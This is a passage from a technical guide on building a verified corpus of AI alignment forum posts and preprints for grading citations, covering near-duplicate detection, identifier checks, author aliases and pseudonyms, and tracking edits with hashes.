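| A short post that mostly quotes it | 300 | 240 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

A program that used only Jaccard similarity would find the full copy but miss the excerpt, which scores no higher than many texts that merely share a long passage. A program that used only containment would find both, but it couldn't tell a complete copy from a fragment, and it would nearly accept the short post as a copy too. Using both measures distinguishes these cases much more clearly.

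The Podbean page, from the Nonlinear Library, a podcast that converts forum posts to audio, is a real excerpt. It has a 39-word introduction followed by about the first 570 words of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, and breaks off mid-word. If the whole post has roughly 4,000 words, the Jaccard similarity is only about 0.14. The containment of the page in the post is about 0.93, or nearly 1 if the program removes the introduction first. This match settles the last seven pairs.

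Shingles are sensitive to small changes. With five-word shingles, replacing one word in the middle of a text changes five of them. Replacing a straight quotation mark with a curly one does the same unless the program treats the two alike. Longer shingles produce fewer chance matches but are more sensitive to such changes. Five words is a reasonable starting point for posts of ordinary length.

Bad text extraction does more damage. In one extraction of the Alignment Forum copy of Riedel and Deibel's post, readers' comments come before the post and the bulleted lists are missing. If an extractor drops 1,000 of a post's 4,000 shingles and adds 300 from the comments, an exact copy would have a Jaccard similarity of 3,000/4,300, or 0.70, and look like a heavily revised version. Where a forum supplies the body of a post separately from its comments, the program should compare only the body.

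### MinHash for large collections

The computation needed to compare every text with every other grows quickly as a corpus gets larger. The 14,271 rows of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* make about 102 million pairs, and each comparison involves thousands of shingles. MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s for the AltaVista search engine, replaces each set of shingles with a short list of numbers.

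It uses a hash function, which turns a shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle. The program applies the function to all the shingles in a text and keeps only the smallest result. For two texts, the smallest number overall is equally likely to come from any shingle in their union. If both texts contain that shingle, their smallest numbers agree. If only one does, they differ. The chance of agreement is therefore exactly the Jaccard similarity:

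P(min *h*(*A*) = min *h*(*B*)) = *J*(*A*, *B*)

Repeating this with *n* different hash functions gives *n* numbers for each text, and the share that match between two texts estimates *J* with a standard error of √(*J*(1 − *J*)/*n*). With 128 functions and a true similarity of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.03, which is small enough to pick out full copies.

The program still has to avoid comparing all 102 million pairs. A common method divides the 128 numbers into 32 bands of four and compares two texts only if all four numbers agree in at least one band. The chance that two texts are compared is 1 − (1 − *J*<sup>4</sup>)<sup>32</sup>.

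| True Jaccard similarity | Chance of a comparison |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.14 | 1% |

This works very well for full copies, but it would almost certainly miss the podcast page. To find excerpts, a builder can keep only the shingles whose hash is divisible by 16 and list the texts that contain each one. Since this rule depends only on the shingle, the builder will always keep the same shingles from a passage that two texts share. About 35 shingles from the podcast page would remain, and nearly all of them would also appear in the announcement.

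An alignment corpus may not need MinHash at first. StampyAI's dataset is about 470 megabytes, or perhaps 80 million words, and an ordinary computer can index all its shingles. MinHash becomes more useful when the builder adds all of LessWrong and large parts of arXiv.

### Same work or related work

A workable rule is to put two similar texts in the same record when they have the same authors and nearly all of each text appears in the other, or when one is an extract of the other with nothing added. A record can hold several titles, since a new title alone doesn't make a new work. Similar texts that don't meet this rule get separate records, linked by a named relation such as "expands", "summarises" or "replies to".

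As a starting point, a program could propose a merge when containment is at least 0.9 in both directions, which implies a Jaccard similarity of at least about 0.82. When containment reaches 0.9 in only one direction, a person should review the pair. These cutoffs are guesses about how forum authors reuse text, so the builder should test them on a few hundred pairs that people have already judged.

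A post that later grows into a preprint usually counts as a related work. The README of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* links to Kirchner and colleagues' paper and to a LessWrong post whose address begins "a-descriptive-not-prescriptive-overview-of-current-ai". The address suggests that the post has a different title from the paper, so a citation of the paper would probably describe the post badly even if both report the same research. The post and the paper should have separate records unless a comparison shows that their text is nearly the same. If the records are linked, a grader can recognise when a model has combined the post's title with the paper's arXiv number, and avoid calling the citation fabricated.

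A preprint and its journal version are usually the same work. Authors may add a paragraph for reviewers, though they tend to keep the title, argument and most of the text. But a journal article with new experiments and a different conclusion should have its own record, even if it has the preprint's title.

Linkposts need different treatment depending on what the poster added. If the post contains only a link, an excerpt or a short note, its forum address belongs in the linked work's record, marked "linkpost" so that a grader can see the address is one click away from the work. If the poster wrote a real summary or argued with the text, people may cite the post itself, so it also needs its own record, related to the linked work by "summarises" or "replies to".

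A sequence reissued as one paper can produce misleading scores. If five posts of equal length make up a paper, each post has a Jaccard similarity of 0.2 with the paper and a containment of 1, the same scores as the excerpt in the earlier table. But each post has its own title and date, and people cite it separately, so it should have its own record with the relation "part of". The program can also compare the paper with the five posts joined together. If containment is high in both directions, the paper and the whole sequence are the same work, and the paper's record can include the sequence's address.

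A crude program could also easily merge two of the podcast's episodes that describe different things by different people. One is the episode of Riedel and Deibel's post. The other is of Gooen's *AI Safety Papers*, which announces a website for exploring Riedel and Deibel's data and quotes the opening of their post. The two podcast pages share the Nonlinear Library's introduction, the quoted passage and three of the four words in Riedel and Deibel's title ("TAI", "Safety" and "Database"). Removing text that appears on many pages of the same host makes this mistake less likely, and so does checking who wrote each post.

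### False merges and false splits

A false split leaves one work in two records. If the EA Forum copy of Riedel and Deibel's announcement had its own record, a grader that checked only the LessWrong record would reject a correct EA Forum address. Splits also distort samples, because a work with two records has two chances of being selected.

Duplicate records can inflate a model's score. Suppose a frame has 200 works, 50 of them cross-posted, and a model correctly cites 60% of the cross-posted works and 30% of the others. Its true score is 37.5%. If every cross-posted work has two records, those works make up 100 of the 250 records, and the expected score rises to 42%.

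A false merge puts two works in one record. If Gooen's post were merged with Riedel and Deibel's, the record would contain two titles and two sets of authors. A grader that accepts any recorded title with any recorded author would then accept a citation that credits Gooen with the database, and the results would not show the error. Merges also spread, since a program that joins *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* has also joined *A* to *C*. If Gooen's podcast page wrongly matched the podcast page for the database, all eight copies of Riedel and Deibel's announcement would end up in the same record as every copy of Gooen's post.

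In a corpus used as an answer key, wrongly merging two texts into one record is usually worse than wrongly splitting one text into two records. People tend to notice and report a split, for example when a rejected address turns out to work, and anyone can repair it by joining the records. To undo a merge, somebody has to work out which title, date and capture came from which text. In doubtful cases the builder should therefore keep two records and link them with "possibly the same as". A grader can then accept either address, and a sampling program can count the pair once until somebody decides whether the texts are the same.

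Under this policy, doubtful pairs accumulate in the corpus if the builder never resolves them, and each user has to decide how to count them. Bibliographers who only want a reading list may reasonably merge more freely, since bad merges rarely hurt readers, who find duplicates annoying.

Merges should also be reversible. Each copy keeps its own title, byline, date and text inside the record, and the log records who or what merged it and on what evidence. If a merge turns out to be wrong, the builder can separate the copy without collecting it again.

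### Identifiers where no DOI exists

Forum posts rarely have a DOI, so the builder needs another way to identify them. The forum's identifier is the best label for a copy, because it stays the same when the author changes the title and can be used to find the post on GreaterWrong and other mirrors. But it can't identify the work, because a cross-posted work has at least two forum identifiers and an essay on a personal blog may have none.

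The corpus should assign each work its own number. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* already partly separates identifying a work from locating it, by keeping each row's `id` apart from its web address. In a verified corpus, the number should contain no title, date or site name, since any of these may turn out to be wrong. The builder should never reuse a number. When two records merge, the retired number should redirect to the surviving one so that readers can still interpret older results.

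Someone can also get a DOI by depositing the text. Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, registers a DOI for each upload. If the depositor adds new versions, each gets its own DOI, and another DOI covers all of them. Rogue Scholar, an archive for science blogs, registers DOIs for posts on participating blogs. Rogue Scholar suits a researcher with a personal blog better than a corpus builder with thousands of forum posts by other people.

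Depositing a forum post to get a DOI helps preserve the text, but it creates another copy with a later date. The DOI doesn't make the post a formally published paper, and citations made before the deposit can't include it. The depositor also needs the right to share the text. The EA Forum announced a Creative Commons licence in October 2022, which may make this easier for newer posts, but the builder still has to check which posts it covers. For most records, a local number and the forum's identifiers are enough. A DOI is worth adding when the author already has one or wants to deposit the work.

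Preprints are simpler to identify because arXiv gives every paper a number and now registers a matching DOI for it. The builder only has to check that the number belongs to the right paper.

### Checking an identifier

A check has two parts. A format test asks whether an identifier could exist, and a lookup asks what it leads to.

| Identifier | Format test | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 17 letters and digits in the examples here, with capitals kept | Request the post from the forum that issued it |
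| arXiv paper since 2015 | Two digits for the year, two for the month, a point and five more digits, sometimes with a version such as v2 | Open the paper's listing |
| DOI | "10.", a registrant's number, a slash and a suffix | Request the registered description |
| Local number | Whatever the corpus specifies | Search the corpus, including retired numbers |

Testing an identifier's format is quick but catches only some errors. Neither arXiv numbers nor forum identifiers have a check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others so that a program can detect typing mistakes. If someone swaps two digits of an arXiv number, the result will often belong to another real paper, because arXiv numbers each month's papers in order. A lookup therefore has to compare the title and authors as well as confirm that a page exists. A corpus can easily include a check digit in its own numbers.

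The README of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* contains a real error that can be used to test identifier checks. Its recommended citation for Kirchner and colleagues' paper is arXiv:2022.4338861. No paper can have this number, because the first four digits would mean the 22nd month of 2020, and seven digits follow the point where arXiv allows at most five. Perhaps someone joined the year of publication to the temporary number that arXiv gives a submission before announcing it, but the README contains no explanation.

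Searching for the title can fail too. The paper's title in the README and on the PDF is "Understanding AI alignment research: A Systematic Analysis", but arXiv lists it as *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), with the subtitle "Unsupervised Analysis". The two full titles contain nine different words between them and share three. A checker that tested the number and then searched arXiv's listings for the exact title in the README would fail twice, and might well conclude that a language model had invented the paper.

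The link in the README leads to the paper's real number, 2206.02841. That number passes the format test, and its first four digits match the submission date of 6 June 2022. The builder can then open the PDF and compare its title and authors with the recommended citation.

The gold record should contain 2206.02841 and both titles, each with the page that supports it. The impossible number is also worth saving, marked as a known error, because people who follow the README's instructions will copy it into their bibliographies, and models may learn it from those bibliographies. A grader that finds the number in a citation can then mark the identifier wrong and still recognise the paper as real.

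## Pseudonyms, co-authors and incomplete bylines

The copies in a record may show different names, so the builder has to determine who wrote the work. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel wrote *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, but a mirror of the EA Forum copy shows only the account name "Jess_Riedel" above the text. If a program copied that name into the author field, a grader using the record would penalise a model for correctly citing "Riedel and Deibel".

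### Posters and authors

An ordinary citation has one place for names, but a gold record needs three:

- the poster, which is the account that published a particular copy;
- the byline, which is the set of names shown as authors on that copy;
- the authors, who are the people who wrote the work, as far as the evidence shows.

The first two belong to a copy of the work, and the third belongs to the work itself. Here the poster is "Jess_Riedel" and the authors are Riedel and Deibel. These two entries don't conflict, so the record doesn't need the status "disputed".

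The mirror probably didn't cause the omission, because it can display co-authors. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) sets out the forum's rules on machine-written text, and the mirror shows both names above the post. This suggests that the forum's own data listed only Riedel for the 2020 post.

Older posts are especially likely to have incomplete bylines. Kirchner and colleagues note that the option to add several authors became available to all Alignment Forum users only in 2019, and that many people may still not know how to use it. A single name on an earlier post is therefore weak evidence that one person wrote it. Citations elsewhere can help a little in identifying co-authored posts. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* cites the site's October 2018 launch announcement as "Habryka et al. 2018", which shows that the post had several authors but does not name the others.

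Missing co-authors also affect research on the field. Kirchner and colleagues found that Alignment Forum posts usually had one author and almost always fewer than five, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. They attribute part of this difference to the forum adding its co-author option late. *What holds AI safety together*, by social science students, maps who writes with whom in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and asks readers to check the data. In a map like this, leaving one author out of a paper with *n* authors removes *n* − 1 connections. Leaving Deibel out of the database announcement would remove its only connection.

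### Finding missing co-authors

A program can miss co-authors even when the forum has recorded them. The client code in *lesspub-schema 1.0.1* requests one `user` for each post, with a username and display name, but no co-authors. A builder should find the co-author field on the forum's interactive query page and test it on a post known to have two authors. The same code describes a cross-post field that contains `foreignPostId`, apparently the post's identifier on the other forum. A program can use this identifier to fetch the other copy and compare the bylines.

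For older posts, somebody has to read the text. Authors often name their collaborators in the first or last few lines, where they also thank people who didn't write anything. Riedel and Deibel thank three people for feedback, none of whom belongs in the author field. The acknowledgements in the EA Forum's policy include thanks to Francis "for writing the first draft", which supports the joint byline, and to Ollie Etherington for building a software feature, which doesn't make him an author.

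Blogs need a separate check because a program has to find the author's name somewhere on the page. Hatwar, Partridge and colleagues (2024), in *Author Unknown*, tested five software packages and a customised model on news articles in several languages, comparing the results with author names that people had recorded by hand. A corpus builder can run a small version of this test by noting who wrote 50 pages from each blog and comparing those names with the program's output.

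The builder should also mark each author field "complete" or "possibly incomplete". A 2018 post with one name and no other evidence of who wrote it is "possibly incomplete". If a model cites that author along with somebody else, the grader should leave the extra name unscored, since it may belong to a co-author whom the builder missed.

### The alias table

People also use different names in different places. According to its *Authors Overview*, OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works, keeps the name printed on each work separate from the person, who has a stable identifier. The index covers over 120 million people. The ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, handles name variants more simply. Its page for *Katherine A. Keith* has the line "Also published as: Katherine Keith".

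The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* stores authors as a list of text strings, which can't show whether two names refer to the same person. A verified corpus needs an alias table that has a row for each account and records the evidence for any link to a published name.

| Handle | Display name | Published name | Dates seen | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| riceissa (LessWrong) | riceissa (Issa Rice) | Issa Rice | From 2018 | The profile states "I am Issa Rice" and links to his website |
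| Jess_Riedel (EA Forum) | Jess_Riedel | Jess Riedel | December 2020 | The post names Riedel and Deibel as authors, and a comment from the account refers to "neither Angelica nor I" |
| jsteinhardt (EA Forum) | jsteinhardt | Jacob Steinhardt | December 2020 | A comment from the account mentions "a review I wrote in 2019", which the post lists under Steinhardt |
| Diffractor (Alignment Forum) | Diffractor | None recorded | By March 2022 | None |

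The dates matter because people rename accounts, and someone else may later take an abandoned handle. Each row also names the forum, since the same handle on two sites can belong to two people. The LessWrong announcement of the Alignment Journal lists a "JessRiedel", without the underscore. This is very probably the same person, but the builder should look for better evidence than the similar spelling, such as which LessWrong account posted the database announcement.

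A link is strongest when it runs in both directions, because anyone can type another person's name into a profile. Rice's profile links to his website, so the builder should check whether the website mentions the account. Another site's bibliography lists Rice's GraphQL tutorial under his published name. That shows how people cite him, but a third party's statement wouldn't justify the row by itself.

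ORCID can provide the same kind of evidence. Researchers create their own ORCID records, can list other names under "Also known as", and choose who may see those names. The builder can use any handle listed there publicly. A missing ORCID record is not evidence either way, since a forum writer may never have needed one.

The main citation styles accept usernames. APA style, common in psychology, cites a forum post's author by name followed by the username in square brackets, or by username alone if the name is unknown. MLA style, common in the humanities, also adds the username in brackets when it differs from the name. A grader should read "Rice, I. [riceissa]" as one author and "Diffractor" as a complete author entry.

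### When to link a pseudonym to a name

Kirchner and colleagues describe "Diffractor" as an undisclosed pseudonym. Their table of the most prolific authors lists the account with 44 of the 988 articles in the group they call "alignment foundations". A corpus that accepted only legal names would lose over 4% of that group, so the builder should include these posts. It is harder to decide whether the builder should also try to find out who wrote them.

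There are good reasons not to reveal the real name behind a pseudonym. People use pseudonyms to keep their forum writing away from an employer, family or a future job application, and they published on that condition. Exposure in a corpus is worse than in a passing comment, because other people copy the data and train models on it, and nobody can recall those copies. A pseudonym can also carry its own reputation. Riedel and Deibel cite an annual literature review by "Larks", as do Kirchner and colleagues, and readers can judge that series without knowing the writer's name.

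Linking names also has benefits. Researchers who post under a handle and publish papers under their own name may want credit for both, and a reader searching for one name should find all the work. Scholarly indexes have long had trouble with this. *Announcing the New OpenAlex Author Data* (Portenoy, 2023) describes "author splitting", in which one person's works end up under several profiles. OpenAlex's new model reduced this by using names, affiliations, co-authors, citations and topics to match works to authors.

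Identifying authors by their topics and collaborators suits papers with names on them, but it would be a bad way to fill an alias table. With a pseudonymous account, it would mean guessing an identity the writer was trying to hide. The guess could also be wrong and attach someone's name to views they don't hold.

The builder can follow one rule for each side:

- **Keep the pseudonym by default.** The handle goes in the author field, nobody working on the corpus looks for the person behind it, and no note or log contains a guess.
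- **Link only what the person has made public.** The evidence must be the person's own statement, such as a profile, a personal website or a signed post. News reports, leaks, similar writing styles and a language model's opinion don't count.

The second rule will leave some well-known pseudonyms unlinked even though everyone in the field seems to know who they are. This makes retrieval slightly worse, but a builder can't reliably tell common knowledge from a widespread rumour. Someone who links two names and later regrets it should also be able to have the row removed from future releases.

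The grader has to follow these rules too. If the public table kept "Diffractor" unlinked but the grader used a private list of real names to give models credit, anyone could learn the writer's identity by submitting citations with different names until one scored as correct. For an unlinked pseudonym, the grader must give every name except the handle the same result.

### Organisations, linkposts and changed accounts

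Some accounts belong to organisations, and software designed for personal names can misformat theirs. Kirchner and colleagues' reference list credits the Alignment Forum to "Infrastructure, L." and a set of conversations to "Institute, M. I. R.". The second is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the software treated the last word of its name as a surname. A gold record should mark each author as a person or an organisation, and store organisation names and single names such as "Francis" as one string.

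An organisation is the author when its account posts a text that credits nobody else. If the text credits its writers, they are the authors and the organisation is only the poster. MIRI's conversations presumably had identifiable speakers, so a careful cataloguer would look for their names.

The account that shares a linkpost may not belong to its author. Kirchner and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's "Current work in AI alignment" at an EA Forum address containing "paul-christiano-current-work", which suggests that the post's title included his name. Authors rarely name themselves in their titles, so someone else probably posted it. If so, the record should list Christiano as the author and the other account as the poster.

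Human bibliographers also mix up these roles. The same reference list credits the website AI Safety Papers to Riedel and Deibel, who compiled its data, although the post announcing the site is by Gooen.

Display names change often, sometimes trivially. The mirror shows Tremlett's name with a blue diamond emoji, which he could remove at any time, so the grader should ignore emojis when comparing names. When someone changes their published name, both names can go in the alias table if the person is happy for readers to see the connection. If not, the old name should come out of the public table. The grader should also stop scoring the author field for that person's older works, because rejecting the old name would penalise citations that match the original byline, and accepting it would confirm the connection.

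A deleted account may leave a post with a blank byline. If an older copy shows a handle, the record can keep it with the date, because people will have cited the post under that handle. The builder shouldn't treat the deletion as a reason to investigate who the person was, and should remove the handle if the person asks.

### Text labelled as machine-written

Since 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put "LLM output" in visibly separate blocks headed with a model's name. The announcement of this feature includes a block headed "Claude Opus 4.6" that describes the new editor. According to LessWrong's documentation for programs, the named model, not the post's author, generated the text in these blocks.

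The site's policy counts text as LLM output if a model wrote it and a person then revised it, or if a person wrote it and a model substantially edited it. Some blocks may therefore contain many of the author's own sentences. The model's name is only a label that somebody types in, and if a program inserts a block without one, the header reads "AI Agent". So the record should note "labelled as LLM output" with the name shown, and leave the model out of the author field. One commenter proposed giving models accounts and naming them as co-authors, but the policy doesn't do this.

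Text outside a block may still contain machine writing. The policy exempts light editing, and the boundary is unclear. One commenter dictates rough drafts, has Google's Gemini model turn them into prose, and then edits the result. The commenter asked whether whole posts written this way needed labels, and the moderators replied that the four posts the commenter linked were fine without them. Posts that predate the new editor can't use the blocks. Under LessWrong's earlier policy, authors could put machine-written text in a labelled collapsible section or quote it with details of the model and prompt, so a builder should look for those marks in older posts.

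The EA Forum's first policy, from May 2026, asked authors to disclose machine-written text themselves (EA Forum, 2026). Some disclosed too much, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts they had barely touched. Since 3 July, a detection program called Pangram has scanned new posts, and the forum labels them "Partly", "Mostly" or "~Entirely" AI-written, or leaves them unlabelled. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little machine-written text would get no label. Authors can dispute their labels.

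An EA Forum label covers the whole post and doesn't identify the model, so it can't show who wrote a particular sentence. If an author cross-posts an essay, one copy may have blocks and the other only a label. The builder should save each copy with its blocks or label and the date, since a successful dispute could change the label.

### Scoring author matches

A grader needs a score that accepts any public alias and gives partial credit when a citation leaves out a co-author. Suppose the record has *g* authors, the citation names *c*, and *m* of the names match. A suitable score is

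*S* = 2*m* / (*g* + *c*)

The score is 1 when every author matches and 0 when none does. It falls when a citation omits an author or adds a false one. For example, citing Riedel, Deibel and an invented third author scores 4/5, or 0.8.

If order matters, *m* becomes the largest number of matching names that appear in the same order as in the record. The table applies both versions to three citations. The first is invented, the second is what a program might produce from the mirror's byline, and the third is the citation recommended in the README of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, with Kyle McDonell's surname spelled "McDonnell".

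| Citation | Authors in the record | Order ignored | Order counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deibel and Riedel (2020) | Riedel, Deibel | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Jess_Riedel (2020) | Riedel, Deibel | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau, McDonnell and Reynolds (2022) | Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau, McDonell, Reynolds | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores in the third row allow one wrong letter in a surname when the rest of the name matches. If exact spelling were required, both would be 0.80. A grader should report misspellings separately, because "McDonnell" clearly refers to the right person and the model may have copied the error from the README.

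Counting author order produces an odd result in the first two rows, where the citation that omits Deibel scores higher than the one that names both authors in reverse. Order can also mean very little. Kirchner and colleagues, for example, note that their first three authors contributed equally. It therefore makes sense to ignore order in the main score and report separately whether the first author is right, since readers often search by that name.

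If a citation uses "et al." and the record has more authors than the citation names, the grader should set *g* equal to *c*, so that "Kirchner et al." gets full marks. If the work has only one author, the grader should count "et al." as one false name, so that "Rice et al." scores 2/3.

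## Edited posts and preprint versions

On 15 December 2020, the EA Forum's topic page on the Alignment Forum apparently consisted of one sentence: "The AI Alignment Forum is a forum for discussing technical research on AI alignment." The page's public history (EA Forum, 2020) lists the first version at 84 characters, the length of that sentence. On 21 February 2021 an editor added 1,402 characters. Only that edit was large enough to contain the founders' long statement of purpose, and it probably added the launch dates too. The later text supports citing the page for the forum's launch in 2018, but the December 2020 version would not have.

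An author can withdraw a claim or rewrite the conclusion without changing the title, author list or web address. A gold record therefore has to name a revision, meaning one saved state of the text. Otherwise a grader can only read whatever text the site shows that day, and a citation that passed in March could fail in April.

### What the forums keep after an edit

LessWrong introduced public revision history when MIRI published new editions of two books of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, *Map and Territory* and *How to Actually Change Your Mind*. A developer updated the corresponding posts and let readers open the older versions, because many comments discussed wording that had since changed. Some of these essays date from 2007, so a post with that date can show text written about ten years later.

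The system has three kinds of edit. A patch fixes something small, such as a typo. A minor update adds information without making old comments or links wrong. A major update makes old comments out of date, and the site marks them as outdated. An icon beside the post's date opens the list of versions, and a link to a particular version keeps showing that version. These links usually have the version number in the `revision` parameter, which a program should keep when it removes tracking codes.

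An edit enters the public history only if the author selects an option for it, so a post without the icon may still have changed many times. LessWrong also stores revisions it doesn't show, including ones saved during drafting. If an earlier wording matters and nobody has a capture, it's worth asking the author.

LessWrong's documented routes don't cover old revisions, so a builder should try GraphQL, requesting any field with "revision" or "version" in its name for a post that has the history icon. The builder can then compare the result with the old text on the site, because a query might ignore the version number and return the current text every time. Without this check, a program would then save several identical copies and label them as different revisions.

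The Alignment Forum shows the same stored post as LessWrong, so an edit changes both. An EA Forum cross-post is a separate entry and can lack later edits. The EA Forum may store revisions much as LessWrong does, since the set-up notes for LessWrong's software, ForumMagnum, include instructions for developers at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum. But a public history for a topic page doesn't prove that ordinary posts have one, so a builder should check a few posts.

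Version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. The topic page went from 1.0.0 to 1.9.0 in 15 months. The middle number rose by one both for the edit that added 1,402 characters and for an edit that replaced six characters with six others.

### Blogs

Blog software often keeps old versions of a post for the owner only, and readers normally see just the current text. WordPress saves a version each time a writer saves a post, and editors can compare two versions side by side or restore one, as Wake Forest University explains to people who run its websites. The owner's history can also have gaps, because WordPress lets owners limit how many versions it keeps. In December 2023 the university reported that unlimited revisions were cluttering its database.

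Some blogs store their pages in Git, a program that records every saved change with its date. If the owner makes the repository public, a corpus builder can get the whole history, which is better than anything the forums offer. *Versioning prose* (2016), a page on Issa Rice's website, describes this method and several simpler ways to mark a change, such as a "History" section or a note beginning "EDIT:" or "ETA:" ("edited to add").

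The page also describes a problem with "last substantive revision" dates, which may lead readers to think the author has updated everything when only one part changed. A copy of *Versioning prose* from 27 December 2016 itself gives 5 December as the date of its last substantive revision. A later copy has a notice that the page has moved, and no revision date.

### arXiv versions and withdrawals

Revisions are much easier to handle on arXiv. When authors replace a paper, arXiv keeps the old text and gives the new text the next version number. An address with only the paper's number opens the latest version, while one ending in "v1" opens the first. The paper's listing gives the date of each version. The DOI that arXiv registers leads to the latest version, so a record also needs the version number. Authors can change the title or the list of names between versions, so the builder should copy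 both from the listing of the version that the record describes.

*Researching Alignment Research*, by Kirchner and colleagues, is listed as submitted on 6 June 2022, with no later revisions. The PDF has a different title, which is therefore probably not left over from another version.

Authors can withdraw a paper from arXiv but can't normally delete it. arXiv adds a new version containing only a withdrawal notice, usually with a short reason, and the earlier versions stay available under their own version numbers. In rare cases, such as a legal complaint, arXiv may remove a text altogether.

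A program that requests only the latest version of a withdrawn paper will find no PDF and might wrongly classify the paper as nonexistent. The gold record should note the withdrawal, its date and the reason, and name the last version with full text. A citation to the paper still refers to a real work, though a reader would want to know about the withdrawal before relying on it.

### Which date is which

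A work can have several correct dates, and people confuse them easily.

| Date | What it records | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First posted | When a particular copy appeared | Using a repost's date for the work |
| Last modified | The latest saved change | Treating a typo fix as publication |
| Made public | When a private draft became open to everyone | Using the day the author began the draft |
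| Imported | When a site took in a post from an older site | Rejecting a post because it is older than the site |
| Formally published | When a journal or conference issued the paper | Overlooking a preprint from years before |

Imported posts can have dates earlier than the launch of the site that hosts them. Yudkowsky began writing on a group blog called Overcoming Bias in 2006 and moved to the new LessWrong in 2009. LessWrong shows his older essays with their original dates, so a grader that rejected every LessWrong date before 2009 would reject real posts.

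The date printed on a preprint can also be misleading. Some authors use the command `\today`, which prints the date the PDF is generated. If arXiv later regenerates the PDF from the authors' files, the printed date can change even though the version hasn't. The date in the arXiv listing is safer to use.

Style guides also complicate the choice of date. *Versioning prose* points out that the website of the CDC, the American public health agency, has separate "last reviewed" and "last updated" dates for a page. APA style uses only the "last updated" date. Two correct citations of the same page can therefore give different years, and a grader should report a match with a revision date separately from an error.

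Riedel and Deibel posted their announcement in December 2020 and later added a licence note that begins "Added May 29, 2021". This wording is helpful because it marks the note as an edit and dates it. They may have made other edits without marking them.

The announcement also describes the paper "Cheating Death in Damascus" as published "only this year", meaning 2020. If the record gave only the date of the last known edit, a reader would think this meant 2021.

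Riedel and Deibel's dating rule moved this paper from its preprint year to 2020. They knew that such moves would distort counts by year, but using the preprint year throughout would have been non-standard and would have required finding that year by hand for every published paper.

The distortion can be large. Suppose researchers write 100 preprints every year, and journals publish 30 of them two years later. A count made at the end of 2020 would look like this:

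| Year | Preprints written | Moved to a later year | Moved in from an earlier year | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 2019 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 130 |
| 2020 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 130 |

Output appears to jump by 30% when nothing has changed. By the end of 2022, the count for 2020 will have fallen to 100.

The rule tends to inflate counts for the latest years, so it can't explain why Riedel and Deibel found fewer technical papers in 2020 than in 2019. They suggest, among other possibilities, that organisations had not yet listed some of their recent papers, which would lower the 2020 count.

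A corpus that records a separate date for each copy avoids the problem. Its users can then count works by the year each first became public, which doesn't change when a journal publishes the work.

### Detecting changes with a hash

Most sites don't give outsiders every old version of a text, so the builder has to detect edits independently. Comparing hashes of the whole text from different dates does this with little computation. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text into a code of 64 letters and digits, and in practice two different texts never share a code.

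The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the raw page.
2. Strip the page furniture, such as menus, vote counts, comments and links to other posts, leaving the title and body.
3. Normalise the spacing and characters, so that a curly quotation mark and a straight one count as the same.
4. Compute the hash of the cleaned text.
5. Store the hash, the capture time in UTC and the version of the cleaning program.
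6. Fetch the page again on a schedule, repeat the steps and compare the hashes.

In the programming language Python, steps 3 and 4 need only a few lines:

```
import hashlib, re, unicodedata

def text_hash(text):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFC", text)
    text = text.translate(str.maketrans("‘’“”–—", "''\"\"--"))
    text = re.sub(r"\s+", " ", text).strip()
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
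```

NFC is a standard that gives each accented letter a single form. A stronger standard, NFKC, is a bad choice here because it turns 10² into 102.

Skipping steps 2 and 3 causes false alarms. Here is the topic page's opening sentence in two invented captures, one from Monday and one from Tuesday:

```
<p class="body-a41">The AI Alignment Forum is a forum for discussing
technical research on AI alignment.</p><span>41 points</span>

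<p class="body-c07">The AI Alignment Forum is a forum for discussing&nbsp;technical
research on AI alignment.</p><span>43 points</span>
```

The raw HTML has a different hash on each day because the site has renamed a style, the score has risen by two points, and a special space has replaced an ordinary one. No one has edited the sentence itself. After cleaning, both captures contain the same 84 characters and give the same hash. A program that hashed the raw HTML of 10,000 posts would report a change on almost every page where somebody had voted, which would make the real edits very hard to find.

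Cleaning can also hide real changes. An author may fix a link to the wrong paper without changing the visible text. To catch this, the builder can compute a second hash from the link addresses and images. The cleaning program should also keep the markers around LessWrong's "LLM output" blocks, because moving a paragraph into such a block changes its attribution but not its words.

The Markdown version of a LessWrong post makes step 2 easier because it contains little besides the post itself. Improving the cleaning program can change every hash in the corpus, whatever the source, so the builder should run the new version on the saved raw pages before comparing them with new captures.

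A reasonable schedule is to fetch each post one day, one week and one month after publication, and then every three months. Authors probably make many of their edits early, when comments point out mistakes. Posts published as unfinished drafts need closer attention, because an author who later finishes one could change most of it. For its Draft Amnesty event in February 2026, the EA Forum invited incomplete posts and offered authors a notice that the text might not be fully fact-checked.

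If two captures of a page differ, they show only that it was edited at some time between them. If the text was unchanged on 1 March but different on 1 June, the record should give that range as the date of the edit, not 1 June. An edit that the author makes and reverses between two captures won't appear in either. The builder should record pages that fail to load separately from edits.

### When an edit needs a new gold record

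A hash shows that a text changed but not how much, since replacing one letter changes the whole hash. The next step is to compare the two texts word by word and classify the difference.

| Change | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | A typo, new formatting, references moved into notes | Save the new text and log the change |
| Corrective | A wrong figure, a misspelled name, a link to the wrong paper | Add a revision to the same record and recheck the affected fields |
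| Substantive | A new experiment, a withdrawn claim, a different conclusion | Add a revision, and consider a new gold record |

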